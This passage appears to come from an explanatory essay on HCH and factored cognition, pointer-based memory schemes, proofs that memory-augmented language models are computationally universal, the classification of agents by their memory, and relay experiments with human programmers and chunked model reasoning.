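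The commenter who defended the analogy also criticized the picture of the human as a polynomial-time machine. They could solve small cases of a famously hard logic problem, they pointed out, but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, though multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how the resources needed grow as questions get longer, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and patience. So the classes can't be used to determine which tasks of a given size are feasible for a team of a given size.

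The same commenter also objected that the proofs have the workers imitate a Turing machine step by step, and did not expect any of the schemes to operate like that in reality. They were more convinced by an earlier proof about debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. In that proof the debaters narrow their dispute to a point the judge can settle, which is also why one would expect debate to reward honesty. The HCH proofs have no similar link to how people would split up a real question. Hubinger answered that one can reasonably read the proofs as something like analogies, which give a sense of how powerful the schemes are in theory.

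The objection is a good reason not to use the proofs to predict what a tree of workers will do. It has less force against using them to show what remains possible when messages are short, because a single strategy is enough to show that, however unnatural it is. If someone gave these instructions to enough workers, the tree could run any program that stops within exponential time.

Some tasks also split naturally into smaller ones. Yang and colleagues trained a small language model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles, such as whether five scientists can each join a project or stay out without breaking any condition on a list. The model first tries the case where one scientist, Alice, joins, and calls itself to solve the rest. If that call returns "No", it tries the case where she stays out. Each call receives the original puzzle and the choices it is testing, but not the reasoning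 from other calls. The model got 98 per cent of easy puzzles right, 95 per cent of medium ones and 64 per cent of hard ones, although it had trained on no hard ones. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and the best of four larger models got 53 per cent of the hard puzzles right. Those models were not trained on this method, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from splitting the task.

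Their experiment with Go on a 4 × 4 board is a fairer test, because they trained identical small models on the same searches and varied only how much text each had in context. The recursive model never had more than 54 tokens in context, while the model that kept everything in one transcript needed up to 16,356. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5 per cent correctly from beginning to end, and the single-transcript model 1 per cent. Both were given the correct earlier text at every step, so these figures exclude the mistakes that build up when a model continues from its own output. Splitting the search also made it longer, averaging 9,876 tokens over about 316 calls, compared with 6,956 in one transcript.

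## HCH variants that give the workers memory

Workers in weak HCH cannot leave information for workers in other branches or send messages longer than a page. Ought's taxonomy, which mostly reviews Christiano's ideas, describes several ways to relax these limits. The variants differ in how much information remains after a worker finishes and how far the effects of her actions extend.

Iteration adds the least. Several workers take turns at the same task, and each of them sees the task, the number of turns left and the partial answer from the worker before her. For three turns, Ought writes this as

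*H*(*x*, 0, *H*(*x*, 1, *H*(*x*, 2, "init"))),

where *x* is the task and *H* is whatever a worker writes after reading the items in the brackets. The innermost worker goes first. She finds the placeholder "init" where a partial answer would be, and learns from the 2 that two colleagues will follow. The last worker sees a 0 and knows that she has to finish.

A worker can influence only the people who come after her, and only through her immediate successor, who may leave out anything she wrote. Since the notes have to fit into a 15-minute turn, the line of workers is a finite-state machine apart from the count of turns, like Turing's clerks when they run out of paper.

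### Pointers to data of any size

Neither the line of workers nor the tree of weak HCH can handle a list with a million elements, because nobody can give the whole list to the first worker. Ought addresses this by letting messages contain pointers. In the multiplication example, the top worker can put brackets around the numbers and ask "What is [300] * [5019]?" Her helper then sees "What is #1 * #2?" He can open #2 and read 5019, and he can pass #1 on without opening it, for instance by asking someone whether #1 equals 1.

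A worker can receive a whole book as a pointer. When she opens it, she sees the first sentence and a pointer to the rest. After reading a few sentences, she can hand the rest to a colleague with her summary so far.

Workers can also return pointers as answers. In Ought's recipe for finding the length of a list, workers use pointers to both the list and its length without looking behind them. A worker asks whether the list is empty and, if it is, answers 0. Otherwise, she asks for a pointer to the list without its first element, asks a copy of herself for the length of that shorter list, and asks another helper to add 1 to the result. She then returns a pointer to the sum. For a list of a million elements, 1,000,001 workers follow this recipe, not counting the helpers who answer the small questions. Because none of them looks behind a pointer, a system can record what a worker does once for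 an empty list and once for a non-empty list, then reuse those responses for lists of any length.

A worker can open any pointer that her parent or helpers gave her, and any further pointers she finds in the material they lead to, but she cannot alter that material. She still influences other people only through the questions she asks and the answer she returns, though a one-line answer can now point to a large amount of material.

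Each page numbers its own pointers from #1, so the labels stay short even when the store is huge. The store has to record what #1 refers to on each page.

### Why pointers are enough for every decidable problem

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some Turing machine always stops with the right answer, however much time and memory it needs. Hubinger proved that strong HCH can solve every decidable problem, and Ought sketches the same idea. The proof starts from the simplest strategy for weak HCH, in which each worker copies the whole tape into her question. With pointers, her question needs to contain only the machine's state, the symbol beside the marker, a pointer to the tape on the left and a pointer to the tape on the right. Each pointer leads to one symbol and another pointer to the next symbol further out.

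If the machine has stopped, the worker returns its verdict. Otherwise she does one step. For a move to the left, she proceeds as follows:

1. She looks up the rule for the current state and symbol.
2. She makes a new cell that contains the symbol the machine writes, followed by the old pointer to the right-hand side. This cell is now the start of the right-hand side.
3. She opens the pointer to the left-hand side. The symbol she finds is now the one beside the marker, and the pointer behind it leads to the rest of the left-hand side.
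4. She asks a copy of herself to continue from there, and returns the copy's answer.

A move to the right works like a move to the left with the directions swapped. The machine that adds 1 to 1011 again needs three workers. The table shows the data the pointers refer to, with the symbol nearest the marker first, although the workers never see all of it.

| | State | Tape on the left | Beside the marker | Tape on the right |
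|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker receives | carry | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | empty |
| Second worker receives | carry | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third worker receives | carry | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Third worker passes on | stop | empty | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

The last row is 1100, which is binary for 12. Each worker read two symbols, the one beside the marker and the one she found by opening the left-hand pointer. She would have read only two however long the number was.

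The proof is by induction on the number of steps the machine has left. A worker who receives a stopped machine gives the right verdict. Suppose workers are right whenever *t* steps remain. A worker with *t* + 1 steps left does one step correctly, then asks a copy, who has *t* steps left and so answers correctly. Because the machine always stops, this covers every case. The tree can solve only decidable problems if the workers follow fixed rules and every chain of questions ends, since one machine could then simulate all the workers.

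The chain needs one worker for each step and one more to report the verdict, regardless of the tape's size. If workers instead ask about single cells, as in weak HCH, and don't store the answers, the computation takes exponentially many workers.

In Hubinger's version each worker still copies out the original problem, but this isn't necessary, because the problem is on the tape at the start and workers can reach it through pointers like everything else. In weak HCH a worker's page had to be long enough to hold the whole problem. With pointers, workers who see only a few symbols at a time can do any computation, which gives some theoretical support to Christiano's plan to protect workers by showing them only a few words.

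Ought and Hubinger both suggest storing the tape as a doubly linked list, in which every cell points to both of its neighbours. This is awkward if workers can't change existing cells, because to replace one cell, a worker would also have to replace the neighbours that point to it, then their neighbours, and so on to both ends of the tape. Two lists that run outwards from the marker avoid this problem and serve as the two stacks that make a full tape.

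### New versions in place of edits

The workers in this proof never overwrite anything. They read old cells and add new ones, and each tells the next where to look. Full computing power therefore requires less than the read-write memory in the original claim. An unlimited store of unchanging data is enough, as long as workers can add to it and pass pointers.

Ought reaches the same result by comparing its system with the programming language Scheme. It expects that workers could easily run a Scheme interpreter, "at least the purely functional version that doesn't have definitions and assignments". An assignment gives a new value to an existing name, so a version without assignments cannot overwrite existing values.

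Workers who want to change something make a new version of it. If a worker asks for a list in sorted order, she gets back a pointer to a second, sorted list, and her old pointer still leads to the unsorted one. The old and new versions can often share most of their parts. In the adding machine, each step creates one new cell and reuses the cells further out.

Sharing works less well when the change is in the middle. To replace one element halfway along a chain of a million, a worker has to copy the 500,000 cells in front of it, because each cell points to the next. If the data is stored in a balanced binary tree instead, the worker needs only about 20 new cells.

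Old versions also take up space. A machine that moves back and forth over the same four squares for a million steps leaves a million new cells behind, whereas Turing's clerk would need only four squares of paper. The system can discard any cell that no pointer leads to, but a worker waiting for an answer still has her pointers, so the system must keep the versions she received. Keeping old versions also lets a supervisor see exactly what each worker had in front of her when she acted, which would be impossible if those versions had been overwritten.

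The proof allows the chain of workers to be as long as the task requires. In the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a reader asked about a fixed tree of ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can put ten questions to the level below. That makes 1,111,111,111 people doing about three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that this was "in the ballpark" of enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the model allowed pointers. He added that the answer depended on the person and was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic.

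The reader pointed out that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what people at different levels of the tree would typically do with their day. Christiano did not answer in the thread. Pointers would help, because a person could pass on a derivation that she had no time to understand. But somebody who doesn't know calculus would still have to work out how to divide up the task of learning it, and neither the reader nor Christiano offered evidence that this is possible.

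### Follow-up questions

Strong HCH also lets a worker return to a copy she has consulted and ask it another question. *Epistemology of HCH* explains that people now call Christiano's original definition "weak HCH" because a later post extended it to the strong version. Others have used plain "HCH" to mean the strong version.

In Ought's scheme, a worker first gets a pointer, @1, to a copy that has not yet seen anything. She asks @1 for the size of a football field and receives an answer along with a new pointer, @2, to the copy as it is after that exchange. She can then ask @2 "What about a soccer field?", which would make little sense to @1. This question creates @3 and leaves @2 unchanged, so she can go back to @2 with a different question as often as she likes.

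Workers can put these pointers in messages. For example, a worker might ask a copy to have two others debate a question and then list their arguments. Passing pointers lets a copy bring what it learned from one worker into a conversation with another, but the second worker talks only to the version she has a pointer to. If two workers both hold @2, neither can affect the answers the other receives.

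Nobody can save a person's state of mind and resume from it twice, so Ought would again let different people take over from one another, each with the written record of the exchange so far. A pointer to a copy is then a pointer to a record, so follow-up questions don't extend the range of problems the tree can solve. Resuming from a saved state is easier with an AI model, because its developers can save and copy its exact state.

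Follow-up questions may do more to change how workers approach a task. In Christiano's training scheme, a person soon has access to models more capable than she is. A commenter on his proposal objected that she could then stop splitting up the task and keep questioning the same copy until it was done. The scheme would then no longer use factored cognition, and most of the work would take place in one growing conversation, which is hard to tell apart from a long-running agent. The commenter thought the designers could perhaps tell people not to do this, but argued that in that case follow-up questions trade security for capability and are not a plain improvement.

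A worker can ask fewer follow-up questions if she can inspect the tree herself. Ought's command for inspecting the computation could also show her the pages of the workers above her. If she doesn't know which unit her parent wants for an area, she can have helpers check those pages. She then also has access to parts of the task that her parent didn't give her.

### Meta-execution

Christiano combined pointers and follow-up questions in meta-execution, a scheme for building a more powerful agent out of copies of a weaker one while preserving its values. Ordinarily, a worker reads her page and chooses what to do next. In meta-execution, a tree of workers makes that choice, starting from the question "What action should we take in context #1?", where #1 is a pointer to the page. A worker who opens #1 may find only that it is a question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3, and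 a worker who opens #2 may find that the word starts with letter #4.

The workers can therefore analyse a text piece by piece when reading it whole would make a person malfunction, as Ought puts it. This protection greatly increases the number of workers needed. If a task takes 1,000 choices and each choice now takes a tree of 1,000 workers, the task takes a million workers. Christiano proposed giving the first worker a budget, such as a billion operations. She uses one operation each time she looks at something or sends a message, and has to give part of her budget to anyone she consults. When her budget runs out, she must reply at once, even if only to report that she needs more.

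A small addition gives the agent a memory. The workers receive the agent's current state with its latest input, and they work out both what the agent should do and what state it should start the next round in. The state is a message with pointers, so it can be any size and no worker has to read all of it. A worker can influence workers who start long after she has finished, provided that those above her include her contribution in the new state.

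This is Turing's arrangement on a larger scale, with a tree of workers in place of each clerk. The individual workers retain no information themselves, but the agent they form can run for as long as someone supplies new inputs. In Christiano's scheme, the designers set out to build this long-running agent.

### Pages that workers can overwrite

Ought then considers pages that workers can edit. In one example, the question is how many US dimes it would take to fill a bathtub. The page has two slots, A and B. Slot A holds the volume of a dime, 0.34 cubic centimetres, and slot B points to a list of five ways to approach the problem. The worker asks a helper to try all five and directs the results to slot A, where they overwrite the dime's volume. A successor who wants to divide the bathtub's volume by the dime's will have to ask for the dime's volume again.

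Edits of this kind damage only one page, so they affect only people who work on the same question and those who rely on their answer. They have the advantage of keeping the page short, and each worker is responsible for only one small change.

However, edits make a series of workers a poorer imitation of a single person. Someone who had worked on the page from the start would remember the volume of the dime after overwriting it, but the next worker sees only the latest version. Ought notes this problem but thinks it may not matter. Designers could ask each worker to spend her 15 minutes making one good change to the page, instead of trying to imitate a person who takes several actions in that time. The workers might still solve the same problems as an agent with a memory, but there would be less reason to expect them to use the same methods.

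The most lasting memory in the taxonomy comes from pages that stay open after they have produced an answer. A page might begin with the question "How many cars are there in the United States?" and the answer "I don't know". One worker after another then makes a small improvement, or passes if she cannot see one. If a worker changes the answer, the system marks the parent's page as stale so that another worker will revise it. It does the same to a sub-question's page if a worker rewords the sub-question.

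Workers can now influence others both above and below them in the tree, and revisions can continue indefinitely. A worker who corrects a figure near the bottom can set off a revision at the top, long after the first top-level worker has left. This makes the system more tolerant of mistakes, because in the earlier schemes a blunder at the top ruins the whole answer. But a later worker can also introduce an error into a correct page. Ought leaves open exactly how repeated revision relates to reliability.

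Each worker sees only one page, so an algorithm has to choose which page to assign next. Ought suspects that repeatedly cycling through all the pages may be good enough in theory, though how the algorithm chooses could make a big difference to efficiency. Each worker still has 15 minutes, but the tree of pages can keep growing and changing for years.

### What overwriting does to a worker's duty

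When data never changes, Ought can describe a worker's job in one sentence: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." Her answer affects other people only if that agent, her parent, uses it.

Suppose instead that workers can overwrite data that others also have pointers to. A parent asks a worker for the lowest price in a long list. She sorts the list in place and reports the first price. In another branch of the tree, a colleague is matching the same prices, line by line, with a separate list of suppliers. Because the sort changed their order, he assigns most of the prices to the wrong suppliers. The parent got the help he wanted and had no way of knowing that the worker had harmed anyone else.

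Ought warns that the intended behaviour becomes less clear when a change can affect distant workers without passing through the parent. To act well, a worker would need to know who else uses the data she is changing and what they expect of it, but she sees too little to know either. Programmers deal with this through conventions about which part of a program may change which data. Christiano considered the reliance on such conventions a basic difficulty for meta-execution, because they differ from one program to the next and the workers would need the right ones from the start. A worker who only answers questions, by contrast, can manage with a general idea of what is accurate and helpful.

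Helpers can still share a notice board even if data never changes. A parent can give her first helper a pointer to the board along with his task, and he can return a new version of the board along with his answer. She gives that version to the second helper, who does the same. Each helper can read what the earlier ones wrote and, in effect, erase it.

The parent decides which version of the board each helper receives, and she can go back to an older one if something goes wrong. This gives less protection if she doesn't read the board, which may be too long for her. If she always passes on the newest version unread, the helpers influence one another much as they would if they could overwrite the board directly. The helpers also have to take turns, or she will have several new versions to merge.

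Some things outside the tree cannot be returned to an earlier state. A user cannot unread a message, and a computer that keeps its files for more than 15 minutes may change state with every command. Ought would treat Google and Wikipedia as fixed data if their results change slowly compared with the task. For users and computers, one option it suggests is a pointer that cannot be copied. A worker who passes the pointer to a helper no longer has it. Sending a message also uses up the pointer, and the reply comes with a new one. This means only one worker at a time can act on the outside world.

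## A language model with an external memory as a universal computer

A single call to a language model is a bounded worker that already exists, unlike HCH, which nobody has built. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proves that one such worker can carry out any computation when given an unlimited read-write store. In earlier proofs of this kind, researchers chose a neural network's weights, the numbers it normally learns in training, to suit the proof. Schuurmans used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights. His proof appears to be the first for a large language model already trained for other purposes.

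### The model without a store

A language model writes one token at a time. Each new token depends only on the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, which is 4,096 tokens long in Schuurmans's example. If the model always picks the most likely token, the text in the window determines the next token and therefore the next window, which adds the new token and drops the oldest. Because the vocabulary is finite, a window of any fixed length has a finite number of possible contents, so the model is a finite-state machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, the number of possible windows has 19,247 digits.

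*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) also proves the converse, that a model with a window of two tokens can imitate any finite-state machine if it has the right next-token rule. One token holds the machine's current state and the other holds its latest input.

### One cycle with the dictionary

Schuurmans's external memory is a dictionary that can hold an unlimited number of named values. The entries whose names are numbers are the cells of a tape, and each holds a 0 or a 1. The entry "i" holds the number of the current cell, and "op" holds the next prompt for the model.

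The system simulates a very small universal Turing machine, with two symbols and 15 states lettered A to O, and Schuurmans wrote a short instruction for each state. Paraphrased, the instruction for state A sets the result to "go to B, write 0, move right", or to "go to A, write 1, move right" if the current symbol is 1. A fixed block of worked examples comes before every instruction to show the model how to handle such conditions.

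A short program runs the same cycle over and over:

1. It fetches the text stored under "op", and stops if that text is "halt".
2. It looks up the cell that "i" points to and puts that cell's symbol into a marked place in the text.
3. It sends the text to the model, which replies with a line of assignments.
4. It replaces the names in the reply with the values stored under them.
5. It writes the assigned values into the dictionary.

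Suppose that "i" is 42, that cells 42, 43 and 44 hold 0, 0 and 1, and that "op" holds the instruction for state A. The program puts the 0 from cell 42 into the instruction, whose condition now reads "if 0==1". This is false, so the model should give the first result, which in Schuurmans's notation is `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`. The program replaces `%[B]` with the full instruction for state B and `%[i]` with 42. It then stores B's instruction under "op", writes 0 in cell 42 and raises "i" to 43. The next two cycles work the same way:

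| Cycle | State | Current cell | Symbol the model sees | Model's reply, in words | Cells 42 to 44 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 42 | 0 | go to B, write 0, move right | 0, 0, 1 |
| Second | B | 43 | 0 | go to C, write 1, move right | 0, 1, 1 |
| Third | C | 44 | 1 | go to E, write 0, move left | 0, 1, 0 |

The model receives one symbol, without the number 42, and its reply refers to the current cell only as "i". The prompt is equally short whether the current cell is number 42 or has a number a million digits long, so growing addresses never fill a worker's page.

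### Why the program in between only matches patterns

An ordinary Python program with enough memory can compute anything computable without a language model. If the program between the model and the dictionary could do arbitrary work, the proof would show nothing about the model. Schuurmans therefore limited it to operations that a finite-state machine can do, such as replacing a marked name with a value. A finite-state machine can also add 1 to "i", since it only has to keep track of a carry, as the earlier machine did when it turned 1011 into 1100.

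Text that the program inserts may itself contain names to replace. If this nesting were unlimited, the replacements would need more than a finite-state machine and would break this rule, but in Schuurmans's prompts the nesting never goes more than two levels deep.

The model and the program are then both finite, and only the dictionary has no limit. The dictionary can find an entry in one step by a name of any length, which Turing did not allow his clerk to do on paper. This makes the system faster than a Turing machine, but it can't compute anything more, since the machine could find the same entry by moving along its tape.

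### Why 29 checks are enough

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations. State F does the same thing for either symbol, so the model can receive only 29 different prompts, whatever is on the tape and however long the system runs. Schuurmans sent all 29 to Flan-U-PaLM and got the right reply each time. He had set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its token choices, to zero, so a prompt that gets the right reply once should always get it. The rest of the proof is the same induction as for a line of workers.

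The model does so little in this system that a card with 29 lines could replace its 540 billion parameters. Even so, Schuurmans had trouble getting the right replies. Some other models failed, and the prompts seemed to work only if they were very terse. He could not get reliable replies to conditions with an "else" branch, and he could not easily use a universal machine with only six states, which would have needed three conditions in each instruction. He expected better models to have less trouble, and these failures are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

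The 29 checks establish everything the model will ever do in this system. As with the line of workers, though, they don't establish what the system will compute, which limits their use to someone who wants to supervise bounded workers.

### Text that serves as its own memory

The pattern-matching program still bothered Schuurmans because it did some of the work in place of the model. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used neither the program nor the dictionary. Their system keeps one long string of symbols. The model reads the first two, its output is added to the far end of the string, and the two-symbol window moves forward by one symbol. Schuurmans and colleagues concede that this way of generating text might seem peculiar, since a chatbot's output comes directly after the text the model has just read.

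It corresponds to a Lag system, which the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system's rules specify what to add to the end of a string based on the symbols at its start. After each addition, the system deletes the first symbol. The string works as a queue, and the system can change each symbol as it moves from the front to the back.

To simulate a Turing machine, the queue also has to record which cell the machine is at. Take the string a b C d, where the capital letter marks the current cell. To move the mark one place to the left, the system sends each letter to the back as a capital if the next letter is a capital, and otherwise in lower case:

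a b C d → b C d a → C d a B → d a B c → a B c d

After four calls the letters are back in their original order and the mark has moved from c to b.

Moving the mark to the right is much harder. What happens to a letter depends only on that letter and the one after it, so information can pass only to the left. A message to the neighbour on the right has to go almost all the way round the queue and then stop at the correct place. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this with two markers, a slow one that advances one place each time the fast one completes a circuit. Simulating one step of the Turing machine on a string of 100 symbols takes 200 calls if the machine moves left and 980,400 if it moves right.

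The 15-state universal machine becomes a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Each symbol combines a cell's content with any state or marker at that cell. Schuurmans and colleagues found a prompt that lists all the rules and comes before every call, and they checked that Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applies each rule correctly.

Of the 2,027 rules, 2,011 add one symbol to the end of the string. The other 16 add two, which lets the string grow when the simulated machine needs more tape. Without those 16 rules, every step would delete one symbol and add one, so the string could never get longer. The system would then have a fixed amount of memory for each input, and Schuurmans and colleagues prove that it would no longer be universal, even though the model would be just as capable.

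They also prove that a far simpler model, the 4-gram, can simulate any Turing machine in this way. It predicts each symbol from the three before it and can be a plain lookup table. They conjecture that almost any language model is a universal computer before any training, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. They call this conjecture extreme and have not proved it.

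Schuurmans and colleagues describe the model as unaided, which is true only in the sense that nothing else computes the replies. Software still has to keep the string, show the model two symbols at a time and append its output to the end. The text itself is now the external memory, so any system that keeps the model's earlier output and later shows it to the model again has one.

### Sorting agents by their memory

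An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Just Automata?*, classify agents by the memory around the model and ignore how capable the model is. They prove one equivalence for each of three kinds of memory:

| Memory | Equivalent machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | Finite-state machine | A voice assistant of about 2018 |
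| A stack of unfinished subtasks | Pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack | An agent that splits "launch product" into nested subtasks |
| Unlimited read-write memory | Turing machine | A research agent that keeps notes in a file and revises a report |

They then apply the classification to groups. Several finite-state agents without a shared store are equivalent to one larger finite-state machine whose state combines all of theirs. With an unlimited store that all of them can read and change, the group is equivalent to a universal Turing machine. This restates the claim about bounded workers for AI agents and, like the original proof, assumes that reads and writes happen one at a time.

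The proofs for the first two classes are short because Koohestani and colleagues define each kind of agent with the same components as the matching machine. The proof for the third class has a small mistake. It keeps the number of the current cell in the agent's internal state, but that number can grow without limit, and the definition allows only finitely many internal states. The theorem still holds because the agent can mark its place in the store instead, as the line of workers did.

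It is harder to tell whether a real agent fits the class. Koohestani and colleagues warn that an agent counts as a finite-state machine only if its designers strictly limit the text that reaches the model and let nothing else affect what the agent does next. Researchers have classified ReAct, a widely used method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, differently because they made different assumptions about it. Koohestani and colleagues put it in the most powerful class because they treat its scratchpad as unlimited read-write memory. Viriyasuthee assumes that it works through nested subtasks with a limited context, and so treats it as a pushdown automaton. Neither classification can be right for every system that uses ReAct, since some keep a file of notes and others do not.

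Koohestani and colleagues conclude that safety is undecidable for agents with unlimited memory. No general method can determine, for every such agent and every unsafe behaviour, whether the agent could ever show that behaviour. Someone could still prove that a particular agent is safe, just as programmers can prove that a particular program will stop although no method works for all programs. A general method exists for finite-state agents, but it may be useless in practice if the number of states it has to search is 19,247 digits long. Koohestani and colleagues suggest having a small finite-state controller decide which tools a more powerful agent may use, because people could check the controller completely.

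### A reasoning function that remembers nothing

Viriyasuthee separates the model completely from its memory. The model becomes a function that takes one record and a few neighbouring records, returns an action and retains nothing. The memory is a network of these records, each with a goal and a response. If the function can rewrite responses, the system can simulate any Turing machine, even when the function reads only two neighbours at a time. Like Turing's clerk working one step per sitting, the function writes the machine's current state and the direction of the move into the record it is about to leave, so that the next call can find the state.

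Viriyasuthee then considers agents that break a task into nested subtasks and cannot rewrite finished work. If each task can have only a fixed number of subtasks, these agents are no more powerful than a pushdown automaton. In weak HCH, a stack was enough for every problem in EXP, but a worker's page could grow with the length of the question. Here the function reads only a fixed amount at a time, and the input arrives piece by piece.

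Whether the function becomes more powerful by retrieving its own old records depends on how it retrieves them. In ordinary retrieval, the model writes a search query based on the text in its context. A limited context allows only finitely many different queries, and these queries cannot distinguish an unlimited number of records. In Viriyasuthee's solution, the memory keeps track of the place by giving each new record a label calculated from the previous record's label, for example by adding 1. The function never receives the label as input, just as Flan-U-PaLM never received the number 42. With this addition, the agent can again simulate any Turing machine, and as in strong HCH, it does so without overwriting old records.

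Retrieval also saves a lot of work, as stored answers did in weak HCH. Suppose an agent has 20 tasks, each dependent on the results of all the earlier ones. By Viriyasuthee's formulas, an agent that cannot look up old results needs between 524,288 and 1,048,575 operations. With retrieval, the number of operations grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of tasks. These figures assume that results stay short, which is realistic for running totals but less so for written analyses.

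### What the proofs leave out

The universality proofs for Flan-U-PaLM and Gemini rely on the model giving the same reply to the same prompt every time. Chatbots and agents usually choose their tokens partly at random, in which case one correct reply to each of the 29 prompts is not a proof. For a 90 per cent chance of getting through a million calls without a wrong reply, the error rate would have to be about one in ten million, and trying each prompt once cannot establish that. In the Lag system, a single move to the right on a string of 1,000 symbols takes 998,004,000 calls, so the same chance of finishing without a wrong reply would require an error rate of about one in ten billion. Repeating each call and taking the most common reply would help if the errors were independent, but it would take even more calls.

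Koohestani and colleagues propose adding randomness to the theory by using probabilistic machines. An assessor would then ask how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state instead of whether it can. The assessor would need the probability of each reply in each situation. Obtaining these probabilities is feasible for 29 prompts but much harder for an agent that reads web pages and its own notes, because it rarely sees exactly the same text twice.

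The proofs also don't cover what a model does when nobody has programmed it to simulate a computer. Schuurmans wrote the instructions, laid out the tape and specified how each reply would be processed, which nobody does for an ordinary agent with a notes file. An agent that uses an unlimited file only for shopping lists is in the same computational class as one that uses it to carry out a plan over several years.

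## Short relays by people and by language models

From September to November 2018, Ought tested whether programmers could hand over their work without the rules that Turing's clerk has for writing his notes. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem and then passed it to someone who had never seen it. The problems came from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require a mathematical idea and a working program. An easy one is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers.

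The first player received only the problem. Later players also got a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. They could change anything in either, so the players had a read-write store. A relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could check.

The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, worked a total of 48 hours and solved four. Ought estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. At that rate, one person could finish all 40 in 13 to 60 hours.

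This makes the relay look far worse than working alone, but Ought warned that it had not compared the two rigorously. The 48 hours of work amount to 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem. Fifteen of the 40 problems had chains of five people or fewer, so they got 50 minutes at most, which might not have been enough for one person either. Most volunteers worked on only a few problems, so they had little chance to get better at handing over their work. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone on problems of this kind. The project's leader later said he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software caused the poor results.

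Some relays went much better than others:

| Problem | Length of the relay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 attempts | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 players | Unsolved, but with steady progress on the mathematics |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 attempts | Unsolved, with an answer that was off by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 players | Unsolved, because of a bug in one line |

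The 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total on Pandigital Step Numbers, more than four times Ought's longest solo estimate. Their program had to count numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. It kept a record of the digits found so far, but a faulty line marked each number's first digit as missing. For instance, the program would have left out 9876543210, because the 9 appears only once. The bug was still there when the last player finished. Each player had only ten minutes, and had to understand the problem and a fairly large program before she could start looking for a mistake.

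### When the notes take up the whole shift

One participant could sometimes follow the earlier work and continue it. At other times they opened a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when somebody had already set out a small, separate task. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

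Players soon began to label their notes and strike out dead ends, so that others would know what to skip. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, some of them used their turns to tidy the document and write out next steps. A reader of Ought's results suggested making this a regular job, so that one in every few players would only organise the notes. A participant said that at least one team had already written that plan into its document.

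Longer shifts would also help. If the notes take eight minutes to read, a relay of ten-minute turns takes five times as much labour as one person working alone with a good memory, but a relay of hour-long turns takes only about 15 per cent more. The programmer who invented the game expected it to be impossible with ten-second turns and a good deal easier with two-week turns.

A sceptic of factored cognition raises another objection, which better notes don't fully answer. The sceptic compares understanding to a team meeting, where someone may sit silently for an hour and speak up only when a colleague suggests an idea that she tried last week without success. A worker in factored cognition delivers her report and leaves, so she isn't there when the idea comes up. Her report may well describe the failed attempt, but a newcomer has to know to look for it.

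Fresh workers could make up for this by comparing every new idea with every old note. If each step adds one idea and one note, a task of 100 steps needs 4,950 comparisons and a task of 1,000 steps needs almost half a million. A search tool would reduce the number, but it finds a note only if the query resembles it, and workers often don't think to search for the most useful connections.

### Reasoning in chunks

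Language models can reread ten pages far faster than people can. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) used this speed to run a relay in which every player is the same model. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer. Normally all of it stays in context, so the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones grows with the square of the length.

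In a system called Delethink, the model writes up to about 8,000 tokens, and the software then clears its context. The next call receives the original question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 tokens. The model can then write another 4,000 before the next reset. Five chunks allow 24,000 tokens in total. Nobody tells the model what to pass on. Training rewards it only for a correct final answer, so it has to learn to write, near the end of each chunk, whatever it will need later.

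Aghajohari and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters in this way, and trained an identical one to reason for 24,000 tokens in a single context. The model that worked in chunks scored slightly higher on problems from three mathematics competitions. It also kept improving when allowed far more tokens than in training, whereas the other model levelled off. The chunked model solved some problems only after about 140,000 tokens, or about 33 handovers.

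The savings depend on how long the model thinks. For an average of roughly 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training in chunks would take the equivalent of seven months on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, compared with 27 months for training with everything in context. At 24,000 tokens, a training step took 215 seconds instead of 248.5. The computer has to process the carried-over text again at each reset, which can cancel out the computational savings for reasoning shorter than about 32,000 tokens.

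By their estimate, 8,000 tokens fill nearly 20 textbook pages, so the carried-over text comes to about ten. Reading a document of that length sometimes took up the relay participant's whole turn. The model has no such trouble with ten pages, but its accuracy was lower throughout training when the note was much shorter, with 2,000-token chunks and 1,000 tokens carried over. It was still more accurate than before training.

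Since the note never grows, the line of calls is a finite-state machine, like any line of workers with a limited store. To find a task where this limit matters, Aghajohari and colleagues tested two larger models, with no training in Delethink, on crosswords, where a solver has to remember the words already in the grid. Working in chunks did about as well as keeping everything in context on 7 × 7 grids, but worse on 14 × 14 grids. Training might narrow the gap by teaching the models what to carry over.

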